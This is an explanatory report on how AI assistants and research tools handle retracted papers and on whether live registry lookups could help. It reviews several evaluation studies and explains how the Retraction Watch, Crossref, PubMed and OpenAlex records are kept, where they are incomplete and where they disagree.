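# Should AI Assistants Check Whether a Claim Still Stands? Live Lookups in Retraction, Drug-Safety and Legal Registries

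## What a status check is and why an assistant might need one

A status check is a lookup that an AI assistant makes, or that other software makes for it, to find out whether something its answer relies on still stands. Much of what people ask assistants about can lose its standing after publication. Journals retract (formally withdraw) papers, drug makers pull medicines from the market, legislatures amend rules, and higher courts overturn rulings. An assistant trained on the original information may keep repeating it for years.

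*When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (McIntosh and Agrawal, October 2026) gives two examples from a small test of ChatGPT. When asked whether there was any trustworthy research on soy labels and taste, ChatGPT picked out one study as "the most directly relevant" and described it as peer-reviewed, without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in April 2017. When asked for a trustworthy article on how TIGIT, a receptor that restrains immune cells, regulates the immune response, it offered a 2015 paper from the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* as the "one authoritative citation" to use. The journal had retracted that paper in July 2024 for falsified data.

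Two answers show that the fault exists, but not how common it is. McIntosh and Agrawal track 45 flagged papers by Brian Wansink, the food researcher behind the soy study, so they did not choose their question at random. Estimating a rate takes many papers and many questions. One such trial, *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026), found that none of nine free AI tools handled all 15 retracted papers correctly. People make this mistake too. Of the soy paper's 94 citations, 19 came after the retraction, as did 60 of the TIGIT paper's 529, though some of the citing papers may well mention the retraction or have been in press when it appeared.

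### A real source whose standing has changed

The status of a paper, product, rule or ruling is whether it still has the standing it had when it was issued. A registry is a maintained record of changes in status. Examples include retraction databases, drug-label databases and legal citators, services that record how later decisions treated a court ruling.

Assistants get sources wrong in other ways too, and the remedies differ. An assistant may cite a source that does not exist. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that a journal editor told the scholar Sarah Richardson about an AI-hallucinated citation involving her work. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary that the journal PNAS retracted in July 2026. Its authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of database ID numbers into formatted references without checking the output, and most of the dozen or so references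 matched nothing in public databases. An assistant may also garble a real source. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) asked Claude to summarize a qualitative study Illingworth had co-written on poetry workshops about environmental change. The summary said the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%, but the study does not deal with memory.

A reader can catch an invented source by searching for it and a misreported one by reading it. Neither helps with the soy paper, which exists and may well contain what ChatGPT attributed to it, but has been retracted. Status checks address only this kind of fault. As the medical researcher Weikuan Gu put it in a report excerpted on beSpacific, the chatbot is "using a real paper, real material". The problem arises when people read the answer and don't click through to see the retraction.

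The same problem occurs outside science. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, studied EU laws whose official text contained a mistake that the EU later corrected. The French version of a 2002 directive said that certain records must be kept for "at least one year", which was later corrected to two. Gracia writes that the outdated wording "is not an invention", because the original stays published and accessible. Someone who checks an assistant's answer against that original will find the same error and think the answer is correct.

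### Why the model does not already know

Every language model has a training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. The cutoff explains why a model has no record of a retraction issued last month, but it can't explain the soy answer, because 2017 is well before the cutoff of any chatbot available in 2026.

Part of the explanation may be that training data often includes a retracted paper but no mention of its retraction. Gracia estimated that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers used for training, contains about 12,200 retracted papers, and that the collection never mentions the retraction for 79% of them. Gracia did not show that this gap causes the wrong answers, but it is consistent with Thelwall's findings from three models running offline. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) concluded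 that they can seldom tell a retracted study from a valid one "unless they are allowed to, and do, check online".

Many assistants search online or in a document store. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching documents at question time and giving them to the model to answer from. This gets around the cutoff only if the fetched documents show that a claim's status has changed. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes how librarians at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, searched for a retracted article in several places. One conventional database put a large red warning at the top of the record. SciSpace, an AI research tool, returned the article with no warning and supplied a PDF that appeared to be the original, unmarked version. A model that answers from that PDF may report its contents accurately but wrongly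 treat the article as still valid.

### Why a web search is not a registry lookup

An assistant with web search can still miss that a paper has been retracted. Search engines rank pages by factors such as relevance and popularity. The results might include the publisher's page with a retraction notice, but they might equally include a copy on a university server, a press release from the week of publication and a dozen later papers that cite it approvingly. According to an MIT Technology Review report preserved in the AI Incident Database, copies of papers are scattered around the web and publishers mark retractions in very different ways. Some labels, such as "correction" or "expression of concern" (a journal's notice that a paper may be unreliable, issued before or instead of a retraction), do not mean that the paper has been retracted.

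A registry returns a dated record of one identified item's status, with a field for the type of change. An empty result also has a more definite meaning than it does in a web search, which can miss a retraction because of poor ranking or a badly chosen query. If a registry has no entry for a paper, nobody had recorded a change there when the registry was last updated. This doesn't prove that the paper is sound, but it is a finding that can be dated and repeated.

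A search may still find the retraction notice, and probably will for a notorious paper. But with a search, the assistant then has to recognize the notice among the other results and decide that it outweighs them.

### One lookup from start to finish

For the TIGIT question, the assistant, or the software around it, first has to notice that the answer depends on a source. That is easy here because the user asked for a citation. If the user had instead asked whether TIGIT works mainly through regulatory T cells, which hold other immune cells back, the model might have given the paper's conclusion from memory without citing the paper, leaving nothing obvious to look up.

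The next step is to identify the exact source. The retraction notice for *TIGIT predominantly regulates the immune response via regulatory T cells*, by Kurtulus, Sakuishi and colleagues, has the same title and authors as the paper it withdraws. The two differ in their DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for each scholarly work. A program that matches on title alone can mistake the notice for the article. In the soy case, the author, subject and year point to "Sensory suggestiveness and labeling: Do soy labels bias taste?", which is easy to confuse with a similarly titled article that the same first author published in 2000.

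Once the software has a DOI, it can query a registry. The obvious one for papers is the database built by Retraction Watch, a blog that has reported on retractions since 2010. Crossref, the organization that holds DOI records for its member publishers, acquired the database in September 2023 and opened it to the public. According to Crossref's documentation page *Retraction Watch*, the database is updated every working day, and anyone can query it online or download the whole file. The file lists the DOIs of the original paper and the notice in separate columns, so a program can search for the paper it is about to cite.

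A program can misread a retraction record by counting the same retraction twice. In a sample reply published by Crossref, a single retraction from April 2023 appears twice, once with the publisher as its source and once with Retraction Watch. The type of notice matters more, and the Retraction Watch file allows four: retraction, correction, expression of concern and reinstatement. Software that treats every match as a retraction will wrongly reject papers that only had a table corrected or that a journal has reinstated.

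A retraction record may also give the reason. The guidelines of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), in a version it has since revised, describe retraction as a way to alert readers to findings that "cannot be relied upon", but they also allow it for redundant publication, where an author has published much the same work twice. McIntosh and Agrawal's two papers include one of each kind. An investigation by an Australian research institute concluded that two figures in the TIGIT paper likely rest on fabricated or falsified data and that a third rests on unreliable data. According to the notice, nobody raised issues about the rest of the data. The soy paper was retracted for "major overlap" with the article from 2000, according to the journal's *Retraction Statement* (2017), and Retraction Watch's *First retraction appears for embattled food researcher Brian Wansink* also treats the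 case as duplication. Some notices say only that the paper has been retracted, as a contributor to COPE's newer guidelines complains in Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*.

The reason affects how the assistant should revise its answer. For TIGIT, it should stop calling the paper authoritative and look for other evidence, especially for any claim that relies on the three figures. For soy, the retraction does not by itself refute the finding. The assistant could instead cite the earlier article, *How soy labeling influences preference and taste*, by Wansink, Park and colleagues, after checking its status too. It probably should not do so without comment, because McIntosh and Agrawal report data problems as well as duplicated text across Wansink's work.

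Last, the assistant tells the user about the retraction. It could instead drop the paper silently, and Labenbacher and colleagues think tools built to review evidence can reasonably exclude retracted papers by default, provided that any they keep are clearly flagged. For general assistants, they lean toward saying what happened, because people have legitimate reasons to ask about retracted work, such as its history or methods. For the TIGIT paper, the assistant would need only one sentence saying that the journal withdrew it in July 2024 over data that were likely fabricated, and summarizing what other studies found.

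### Four answers to the question

The question of whether an assistant should run status checks has at least four defensible answers. They differ in who does the checking and when, and the choice between them depends a good deal on how much delays and failed lookups matter.

One option is for an assistant to check every time an answer relies on something that can lose its standing. The best reason to do this is that the text of a retracted paper reads exactly as it did when it was valid, so nothing in it prompts the model or the user to check. Users will not ask about retractions unprompted either. In an earlier test of ChatGPT, Thelwall's team deliberately did not ask whether articles had been retracted, "because that's not what a user would do", Thelwall told The Scientist in *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*. Labenbacher and colleagues add that nobody can remove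 retracted information from a model once it is trained, so they favor checking the model's drafted answer against live sources such as Crossref.

Retractions are rare, which favors checking only when the stakes are high. Gracia drew one sample from 52,975 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. EASE's *Crossref acquires and opens Retraction Watch data* (2023) put Crossref's holdings at about 150 million DOI records. The ratio is roughly one in 3,000, but this is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different years and not every DOI belongs to a paper. Even if the true share were several times higher, nearly every lookup would find no retraction. An assistant might then sensibly save lookups for questions where a withdrawn source could hurt someone, which is more likely with cancer immunology than with the taste of soy.

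Someone could also clean or label the document collection beforehand, so that the work is done once per document instead of once per question. Gracia, who co-founded a company that develops knowledge tools for businesses, argues for this and tested labels in an experiment. Five models saw the original and corrected wording of a legal passage side by side and had to choose the one that applies. Without labels, they chose the corrected wording 53% of the time, which is about chance. When each version was dated and the correction was marked as such, the four larger models chose correctly 99 to 100% of the time. The labels were in the prompt, so the result applies to collections that a model reads when answering a question; Gracia did not measure the effect of labels in training data. Much of the information needed for labeling is already public, since Crossref publishes retractions and the EU's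 legal portal links laws to their corrected versions.

The remaining option is to leave checking to the user, who knows what the answer is for. A student settling an argument about soy burgers and a doctor drafting a treatment guideline can ask an assistant the same question but need quite different levels of care. Whoever writes a scientific article also "ultimately carries the responsibility" for what it contains, according to Labenbacher and colleagues. Tools for checking exist. The librarians at Memorial Sloan Kettering used a browser extension that shows retraction warnings in search results. The reference manager Zotero flags retracted papers in a user's library, though a contributor to its forum, in *Retracted articles* (2026), found one that it had missed. McIntosh and Agrawal call having to question every piece of information "taxing" and want journals, funders and AI companies to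 take on the burden.

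## How assistants treat withdrawn research today

Since at least 2024, researchers have tested how AI models and products handle retracted papers. In one test the model never mentioned a retraction, while in another ChatGPT warned about the retraction in half of its answers. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers asked and whether the model could search.

### What models remember without searching

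A model that runs offline can draw only on its training and the text it is given. In April 2026 Thelwall reported on three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, Google's Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek R1 70B. The test favored the models because its 161 retracted papers had received some of the most attention in news media, Wikipedia and social media, and journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training cutoffs. Thelwall gave each model a title and abstract and asked directly whether the article had been retracted. If so, the model had to explain why and copy out the retraction notice.

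GPT OSS recognized 29 of the 161 papers (18%), Gemma 25 (16%) and DeepSeek 19 (12%). The models tended to recognize the same papers, so these were not lucky guesses. All three recognized 14 papers, compared with fewer than one expected if their answers were independent, and all three missed 125. Some retractions therefore do leave a trace in training, but only a small minority, even among famous ones.

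When a model wrongly said a paper had not been retracted, it often explained that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction. It had apparently treated the question as one about the text it was reading. That works well enough when the text carries a label. Thelwall's comparison set of valid papers accidentally included three whose titles began with "RETRACTED:". Given the full text, the models called these papers retracted in eight of nine replies. In the ninth, DeepSeek wrote that the title and abstract gave no indication of a retraction.

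Models often gave a false explanation for a correct verdict. Gemma correctly said that a famous paper on superconductivity had been retracted, but attributed the retraction to poor reproducibility and data fabrication. According to the retraction notice in *Nature*, the paper misreported where the materials came from, how the measurements were made and how the data were processed. Models that offered details often got the journal's name wrong and almost always got the volume number wrong. Since the reason for a retraction affects how an assistant should revise its answer, a made-up reason can do harm even when the verdict is right.

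Thelwall measured false alarms by asking the models the same question about 34,070 valid papers from eight journals of the open-access publisher MDPI. Given the full text, they wrongly said a paper was retracted 55 times and correctly said one was not retracted 48,977 times, an error rate of 0.11%. Given only titles and abstracts, they raised 28 false alarms. The full-text rate excludes another 46,968 replies, almost half of the total, in which the model gave no answer or ignored the requested format, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

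Some of the false alarms came with a complete but invented retraction notice. For one valid paper in *Fractal and Fractional*, a model made up a notice from the editor-in-chief of a different journal. The notice alleged verbatim overlap with three earlier works, said an independent review had found mathematical inconsistencies, and cited COPE's guidelines. Only the paper's title was real. A user who asks a model for the official notice behind its verdict may therefore get a convincing but fake notice.

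The false-alarm rate is only 0.11%, but retractions are rarer still. If roughly one paper in 3,000 is retracted, as the figures from Gracia and EASE suggest, a model with these error rates that checked 3,000 ordinary papers would raise about three false alarms and have at best an 18% chance of spotting the one real retraction. An offline model's statement that a paper has been retracted is therefore weak evidence on its own, and Thelwall considers it safe to ignore.

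A model also can't make up for gaps in its training by judging the paper itself. When Thelwall asked the same three models whether papers in the comparison set contained clear errors of method, the models reported such errors in most of the papers. In every journal, Gemma reported them in at least 97% of the papers it gave an answer for. A model that reports errors in nearly every paper doesn't help identify the few that journals have withdrawn.

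### When nobody asks about retractions

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, tested whether the model mentions a relevant retraction when the user hasn't. In September 2024 they gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the titles and abstracts of 217 well-known papers. Journals had retracted, corrected or flagged most of them, and critics had raised concerns about the rest. They asked the model to grade each paper's quality on the scale the UK uses to assess university research, from one star to four ("world leading").

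The team repeated the request 30 times per paper, producing 6,510 reports. None mentioned a retraction, a correction or an ethical problem with the paper. Almost three-quarters of the papers averaged between three and four stars. The training cutoff explains very little of this, because only eight of the 217 papers were first seriously criticized after it.

Two records that the team later excluded had a retraction notice in place of the abstract. They averaged 1.01 and 1.13 stars, close to the bottom of the scale. The model may have given low scores because the notices reported a retraction, but a notice contains no study to grade, so any text without findings might have scored just as low.

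The same team also extracted 61 claims from retracted papers and asked GPT-4o-mini ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers were wholly or partly positive, and for 12 claims all ten answers were yes. One claim was that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known species of cheetah. The only fossil of that species is a forgery, and the journal had retracted the paper in 2012. The two-thirds figure is not an error rate, because a claim can be true even if the paper that made it was fraudulent, and Thelwall and colleagues could not check most of the claims.

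GPT-4o-mini was more cautious about some health topics. It expressed doubt about five claims in all ten answers, and three of those claims were about COVID-19. The team suggests that either its training data covered these subjects extensively or its training added safeguards for them. Either would protect users only on topics that had already become public controversies, and most retracted papers never cause one.

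### A reference list full of one author's papers

Authors might check their references by pasting the list into a chatbot and asking which papers have been retracted. Konradin Metze and colleagues tried this in 2025 with 21 chatbots, including ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. Their list of 132 papers included the 50 most cited retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher who tops Retraction Watch's ranking of authors by number of retractions. It also included his 50 most cited unretracted papers and 32 papers by other people named J. Boldt.

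On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers, though this was far more than Thelwall's offline models found. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers and about 4.5% of the papers by the other Boldts. These averages mean that at least three in ten of the papers the chatbots called retracted were probably valid. An author who trusted the chatbots would have deleted valid references and kept more than half of the retracted ones.

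The chatbots flagged Boldt's valid papers at more than 150 times the 0.11% rate that Thelwall measured. The most likely reason is the author's name. Thelwall's prompts left out author names, so the models could use only the content. Metze's list showed the name on every line, and a model trained on many articles about Boldt's retractions may associate the name with retraction in general rather than with specific papers. Results within Metze's list support this explanation, since the same chatbots answering the same prompt were about four times as likely to flag a valid paper if it was by Boldt.

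Even the other Boldts fared much worse than the MDPI authors. The shared surname and initial may have led to some cases of mistaken identity. The wording of the question may also have contributed, because asking which papers on a list have been retracted implies that some have. More than a third of the papers on Metze's list had been retracted, so a chatbot that guessed freely would often have been right. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes. An assistant risks treating an author's record as if it were the status of each paper. Boldt's valid papers have not been retracted, though they may well deserve extra scrutiny.

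In July the team retested seven of the chatbots with the original prompt and a shorter one. The chatbots now hedged more than in April, often describing a paper as "worth double-checking" or likely to be one of the retracted ones instead of calling it retracted or not. Metze told Retraction Watch that this is useless in practice. That seems a little harsh, since a hedge that leads someone to check a registry is better than a confident mistake. But hedging about much of the list saves the user no work.

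Serge Horbach, who studies the sociology of science at Radboud University, took the result as a warning against using language models this way. Thelwall answered that a conscientious author might do exactly this. Both can be right, because it is natural to give a chatbot this task, and the chatbots of 2025 did it badly.

### Products that look papers up

A chatbot with web search, or a research tool with its own collection of papers, should do better because it can find the retraction notice. Between June and September 2025, Labenbacher and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of such products. They tested the free versions of nine tools on 15 retracted papers. Ten were the most cited retracted papers ever, including Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper in *The Lancet*, and five were the most recently retracted as of May 23, 2025.

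Each tool answered five questions per paper. The first two gave only keywords and asked for an overview of the topic and for relevant articles. The third gave the paper's title and authors and asked for a summary. The fourth asked whether the paper had been retracted, and the fifth asked why. A tool failed any of the first three questions if it used the paper without a warning. On the last two, vague wording such as "controversial" counted as wrong. The researchers asked every question twice to check whether the answers were consistent.

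| Tool (free version, mid-2025) | Papers with all five answers right (of 15) | Papers used without warning in topic overviews (of 15) | Repeated answers that changed the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 7% |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 16% |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 3% |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 16% |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 23% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 11% |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 25% |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 11% |
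| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 9% |

With only 15 papers, the differences among the general chatbots mean little. The gap between them and the three research tools is harder to dismiss, because the chatbots handled 36 of 90 cases perfectly and the research tools none of 45. Labenbacher and colleagues could not establish the cause, but they suspect that several research tools rely on their own databases and don't update them regularly from sources that record retractions. If so, relying on a curated collection can make a tool worse at identifying retracted papers, because a general chatbot that searches the open web might at least find the retraction notice. OpenEvidence, a tool for health professionals that the team analyzed separately, did well on topic overviews but was poor at identifying retracted papers.

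Copilot has the best figure in the topic overview column, but the column is hard to interpret because a tool also passes if it never finds the paper, or finds it and chooses a better one. To see how often tools find a given paper, the researchers later repeated the first two questions with valid papers. The tools found the target in up to 90% of cases, but these were newer versions, so the comparison is only approximate. The researchers did not ask whether the valid papers had been retracted, so the study could not detect a tool that scored full marks on the fourth question by calling every paper retracted.

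In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) turned the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers into questions of the form "Which study concludes that ...?" and put them to ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-v3 and Grok 3 in 2025. These questions made it much harder for a model to avoid the retracted paper, because naming that paper is the correct answer. The model's answer is at fault if it leaves out the retraction.

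ChatGPT relied on a retracted paper in 74 of its 93 answers. It pointed out the retraction in 46 or 47 of them (the text and the table differ), each time explaining the reason and advising caution. Grok relied on 69 retracted papers and mentioned the retraction for 32. (One passage gives 53 instead of 69, which can't be right because Grok and ChatGPT had 59 papers in common.) So when they used a retracted paper, ChatGPT gave no warning more than a third of the time and Grok more than half. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper, without a warning, but this low count doesn't show that it avoids retracted work, because it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers.

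*Dead Science Walking* (2026), a later paper on AI systems that do scientific research, presents the study's results more harshly, citing it as showing that the three models used 84 of the 93 retracted articles. That figure counts every article that at least one model relied on, even when ChatGPT or Grok gave the proper warning, so it is a poor measure of how often users were misled.

MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) describes a test of tools sold for research. In June 2025 its journalists asked the tools questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging, taken from an earlier study by Gu's team. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without noting a retraction. By August, Consensus had added better retraction data and cited only five. Elicit might have cited few because it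 removes papers that the research catalogue OpenAlex marks as retracted, or because it found fewer of the 21. The test can't distinguish these explanations because it included no valid papers for comparison.

Gu's team had used the same 21 papers to test ChatGPT running GPT-4o. According to MIT Technology Review, it referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. That is a far lower share than the 74 of 93 in the stem-cell study, which used the same model. The two studies covered different subjects, but the gap is probably due more to the stem-cell questions, which practically required one particular paper. Labenbacher and colleagues, describing what appears to be the same imaging study, write that ChatGPT referred to retracted work without acknowledging the retraction in more than 70% of prompts. The two accounts can't both be right, but the count of five is specific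 enough to check.

The librarian Aaron Tay tested a wider range of products with a single well-publicized paper from 2020 on mentorship in academic collaborations. The products included Elicit, scite and Undermind, as well as the "deep research" modes of OpenAI, Gemini and Perplexity, which search at length before they write a report. Tay recalls in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* that the systems retrieved and summarized the retracted study when given its title as a question. A test of one paper can't show how often this happens, but Tay's follow-up raises a problem that the larger tests miss, which is that users also upload PDFs of retracted papers to assistants. A file saved before the retraction isn't marked as retracted, so better search won't help if the assistant answers from the file alone.

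### How far these results carry

None of these tests measures how often an ordinary answer rests on retracted research, because the researchers started from retracted papers and wrote questions that led to them. They also favored prominent cases: the most cited retractions, the most discussed ones, or the work of an author with an extreme record. Yao's team searched PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, for titles containing "retracted" or "retraction", so it missed retracted papers whose titles lacked those words. Assistants probably have more trouble noticing obscure or poorly labeled retractions, although they will also come across them less often.

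There is even less evidence on false alarms. Apart from Metze's list, the only product test that checked for them was the stem-cell study, which included 20 valid papers. None of the three models called any of them retracted. This is reassuring but far from conclusive, because a model that wrongly flags one valid paper in seven would still flag none of 20 about one time in twenty. DeepSeek's result is even weaker evidence, because the model invented references for all 20 papers.

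The other big limitation is the age of the models. All the larger tests used models from 2024 and 2025, including Thelwall's, which appeared in 2026. Labenbacher and colleagues used free versions and warn that paid ones may retrieve more. *Dead Science Walking*, which argued in June 2026 that the problem was urgent, still relied on the results for GPT-4o-mini and the three stem-cell models. There seems to be no comparable audit of models released in 2026.

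Older findings about language models often fail to hold for newer ones. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited claims on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They found that 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened significantly. For example, 55% of the citations in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fake in 2023, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any when given the same prompts. DeepSeek's 82 invented references are therefore weak evidence about current models.

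It is less clear whether assistants' failure to mention retractions has also become less common. The effects that disappeared in Queen and Zou's tests were mostly failures of capability, while those that persisted had more to do with preferences and judgment. Handling a retracted paper involves both. A newer model is probably better at finding and understanding a retraction notice, but it also has to look for one without being asked.

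The only available test of a chatbot from late 2026 is McIntosh and Agrawal's pair of questions about soy labels and TIGIT. They do not name the version of ChatGPT. Both questions asked for *trustworthy* research, a clearer hint than users gave in most of the earlier tests, but ChatGPT missed both retractions.

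## How retractions are recorded, and what the databases miss

An assistant can look up a retraction only if someone has recorded it. The retraction that librarians at Memorial Sloan Kettering used to test research tools is easy to trace from journal to database. In 2021 *Breast Cancer Research* published a paper by Wu, Sharma and colleagues reporting that tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug, suppresses the spread of certain tumors to the brain. The journal retracted the paper on May 12, 2025.

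### From the journal's decision to a record

Deciding to retract a paper probably takes longer than any later step. In November 2026 the Israeli science site Hayadan reported that retracting a flawed paper takes about three years. The tamoxifen paper stood for about four, and the TIGIT paper for nine. The US National Academies, whose new report Hayadan was covering, want journals to finish each inquiry within 25 weeks. Until the journal decides, a registry usually has nothing to return unless the journal publishes an interim notice, as the National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions* recommends.

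Once the editors decide to retract a paper, the journal publishes a retraction notice. According to MSK Library, the tamoxifen notice has its own number in PubMed, and the publisher put a red banner on the article's page with a link to the notice. PubMed labels retracted papers "Retracted Publication" and the notices "Retraction of Publication", and programs can read both labels.

The publisher is also supposed to report the retraction to Crossref by sending metadata, the structured data that describes a publication. But Crossref says its member publishers never reported many of the retractions in the Retraction Watch database.

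Retraction Watch's staff find retractions themselves by searching scholarly databases and publishers' websites and following up tips from readers, and they verify each one by hand before adding it. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) points out that the computing society ACM moves removed articles to a "dark archive", so the Retraction Watch database may hold records that ACM's own library no longer shows.

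Search tools come last in the chain, and they can fail to show that a paper was retracted. Elicit's summary of the tamoxifen paper did not mention the retraction, though every page of the linked PDF had a retraction stamp. Consensus gave no warning either, but it linked to the publisher's page, which marked the retraction. When the librarians asked SciSpace's chat whether the article had been retracted, it replied, "Sorry, this is not discussed in the paper."

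No one seems to have published a measurement of how long a retraction notice takes to reach a database. The Retraction Watch file is updated daily, but this limits the delay only after staff have found and checked a retraction. Someone could measure the rest of the delay, since the file is under version control, which records each change. Crossref's *Ticket of the month* (2024) advises users who want to track additions to copy that history. Even a delay of several weeks would be short compared with the three years before the decision to retract, when no registry lookup can help.

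### What a program gets back

The Retraction Watch file has 20 columns. Besides the two DOIs and the type of notice, they include the title, authors, journal and publisher, the dates of the paper and its retraction, the reasons, and the PubMed IDs of the paper and the notice. One column shows whether the notice is paywalled.

To check a single paper, a program can send the paper's DOI to Crossref's API, the interface through which software requests data. The reply has a field called "updated-by", which shows any retraction and its date. Entries from Retraction Watch also carry a record number, which the program needs to look up the reason for the retraction in the downloadable file.

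This lookup can fail without producing an error. Crossref warns that an older, experimental version of the interface now returns out-of-date Retraction Watch data, so software that still uses it could miss every recent retraction. Some records have no DOI, so the column is blank or contains "unavailable", and a search by DOI will never find the paper. The program can fall back on the PubMed number, but where that is also missing the file may contain a zero, and software that treats the zero as a real PubMed number could match all of these records to one another.

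Some records also misspell the type of update. In August 2026, *Science has no Shepard's*, a study of public retraction data by the consultancy Tesseract Academy, found 34 different values in the Crossref field for update type, although Crossref's rules allow 12. One paper whose title begins with "RETRACTED" had the type "retration", so a program filtering for "retraction" would miss it. Such errors are rare, affecting 365 of 475,593 records.

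### How much the databases hold

When Crossref bought the Retraction Watch database in September 2023, the database held about 42,800 retractions, compared with 13,500 in Crossref's own records, according to infoDOCKET (2023). By August 2026, Tesseract Academy counted 60,247 retracted DOIs in Retraction Watch and 78,907 in Crossref. The two shared 58,449, or 72% of the combined total. Another 20,458 were only in Crossref, and 1,798 were only in Retraction Watch.

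It is unclear whether the Crossref count includes the entries that Crossref now copies from Retraction Watch. If it does, some of the agreement between the two sources comes from comparing Retraction Watch entries with their own copies, and publishers report fewer retractions than the figures suggest. Either way, a program that searches only the Retraction Watch file will miss many papers that Crossref's own interface marks as retracted.

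Sebo and Sebo (2025) made a more controlled comparison in *Comparing the performance of Retraction Watch Database, PubMed, and Web of Science*. They chose 131 high-impact medical journals that all three databases cover, and collected all 878 retracted publications from those journals that at least one database listed in December 2024.

| Database | Share of the 878 found | Best field | Worst field |
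|---|---|---|---|
| Retraction Watch | 92.8% | Anesthesiology, 99% | Gynecology and obstetrics, 75% |
| PubMed | 86.3% | Anesthesiology, 97% | Radiology, 52% |
| Web of Science | 83.6% | Anesthesiology, 96% | Gynecology and obstetrics, 58% |

Retraction Watch's poor result in gynecology and obstetrics comes mostly from one journal, *Obstetrics & Gynecology*, where it listed 22 of 47 items. Many of the missing items were guidelines from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists. Of the 63 items it missed across all fields, 24 were guidelines, 21 were research articles and most of the rest were letters or commentaries. This gap is troubling for a medical assistant, which is at least as likely to rely on a guideline as on a single study.

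The true coverage is probably somewhat lower, because Sebo and Sebo could not count retractions that all three databases missed. They also checked 99 randomly chosen entries and found that two papers listed as retracted were not.

Bakker, Reardon and colleagues, in *Evaluating Approaches for Identifying Retracted Articles and Retraction Notices*, report a higher figure for PubMed, whose labels identified 94.6% of retracted papers in August 2024. Their list included only papers that PubMed holds and Retraction Watch had recorded as retracted, so it left out any retractions that Retraction Watch had missed. In the same test, the labels in Embase.com, another large medical database, identified 40.6%, and those in PsycINFO, which covers psychology, identified 34%. The reference managers EndNote and Zotero rarely found more than 64%, so the retracted paper that Zotero missed for a forum contributor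 was not a rare exception.

### Why the databases disagree

Schneider and colleagues' *Assessing the agreement in retraction indexing across 4 multidisciplinary sources* (2023) found that only 3% of retracted publications were marked as retracted in all four of Crossref, Retraction Watch, Scopus and Web of Science. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in coverage, since a database can't mark a paper as retracted if it never indexed the journal.

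*Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing*, by Salami, McCumber and Schneider, compared 11 databases only on the publications that each one covers. Even so, the databases disagreed on 93% of roughly 83,000 items, according to Tesseract Academy's account of the study. This measure is strict, because one database differing from the rest counts as disagreement.

Tesseract Academy compared Retraction Watch and Crossref with Europe PMC, which covers the life sciences, and the research catalogue OpenAlex. Together, the four sources listed 137,243 DOIs as retracted, but only 19% of these were listed by all four. Some of the disagreement arises because databases label retraction notices as retracted papers. OpenAlex did this with 94.5% of notices, including *Nature*'s 2023 notice retracting a claim of near-room-temperature superconductivity, while Crossref did it with 0.9% of the same notices.

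The error accounts for 40,430 of the DOIs. Leaving them out raises the agreement from 19% to about 27%, and Europe PMC's narrower scope would explain part of the remaining disagreement. A retraction notice is often the best source on why a journal withdrew a paper, but an assistant using a tool that filters out everything OpenAlex marks as retracted would exclude the notice too.

OpenAlex does much better at marking the papers themselves. Tesseract Academy found only 22 unmarked among 20,779 retracted papers, and Gracia found five among 397. But OpenAlex takes its retraction data from Retraction Watch, according to the documentation for *retraction*, a program that checks reference lists. A retraction missing from one will often be missing from the other, so OpenAlex isn't a useful check on Retraction Watch.

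### The 2024 recommendations for publishers

In June 2024 the National Information Standards Organization (NISO), a US standards body, published recommendations to make retraction records more consistent. A group of 26 people, including representatives of publishers and database providers, had worked on them for two years, according to Retraction Watch's *How you can help improve the visibility of retractions* (2024). The recommendations cover retractions, expressions of concern and removals, in which a publisher takes down the article itself. They describe what metadata to create after the editors have decided, how to pass it on to other databases, and how to show readers the status of the original work. Bakker (2024) refers publishers to organizations such as COPE for guidance on the decision itself.

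Nobody has to follow NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), which calls all its elements "discretionary" and lets users adapt them to their needs. There seems to be no audit of how many publishers comply, but Crossref records give some indication. Tesseract Academy found a matching Crossref entry for 98.9% of the retracted papers published by Elsevier, the largest scientific publisher. Some other publishers had no matching entry for hundreds of retracted papers.

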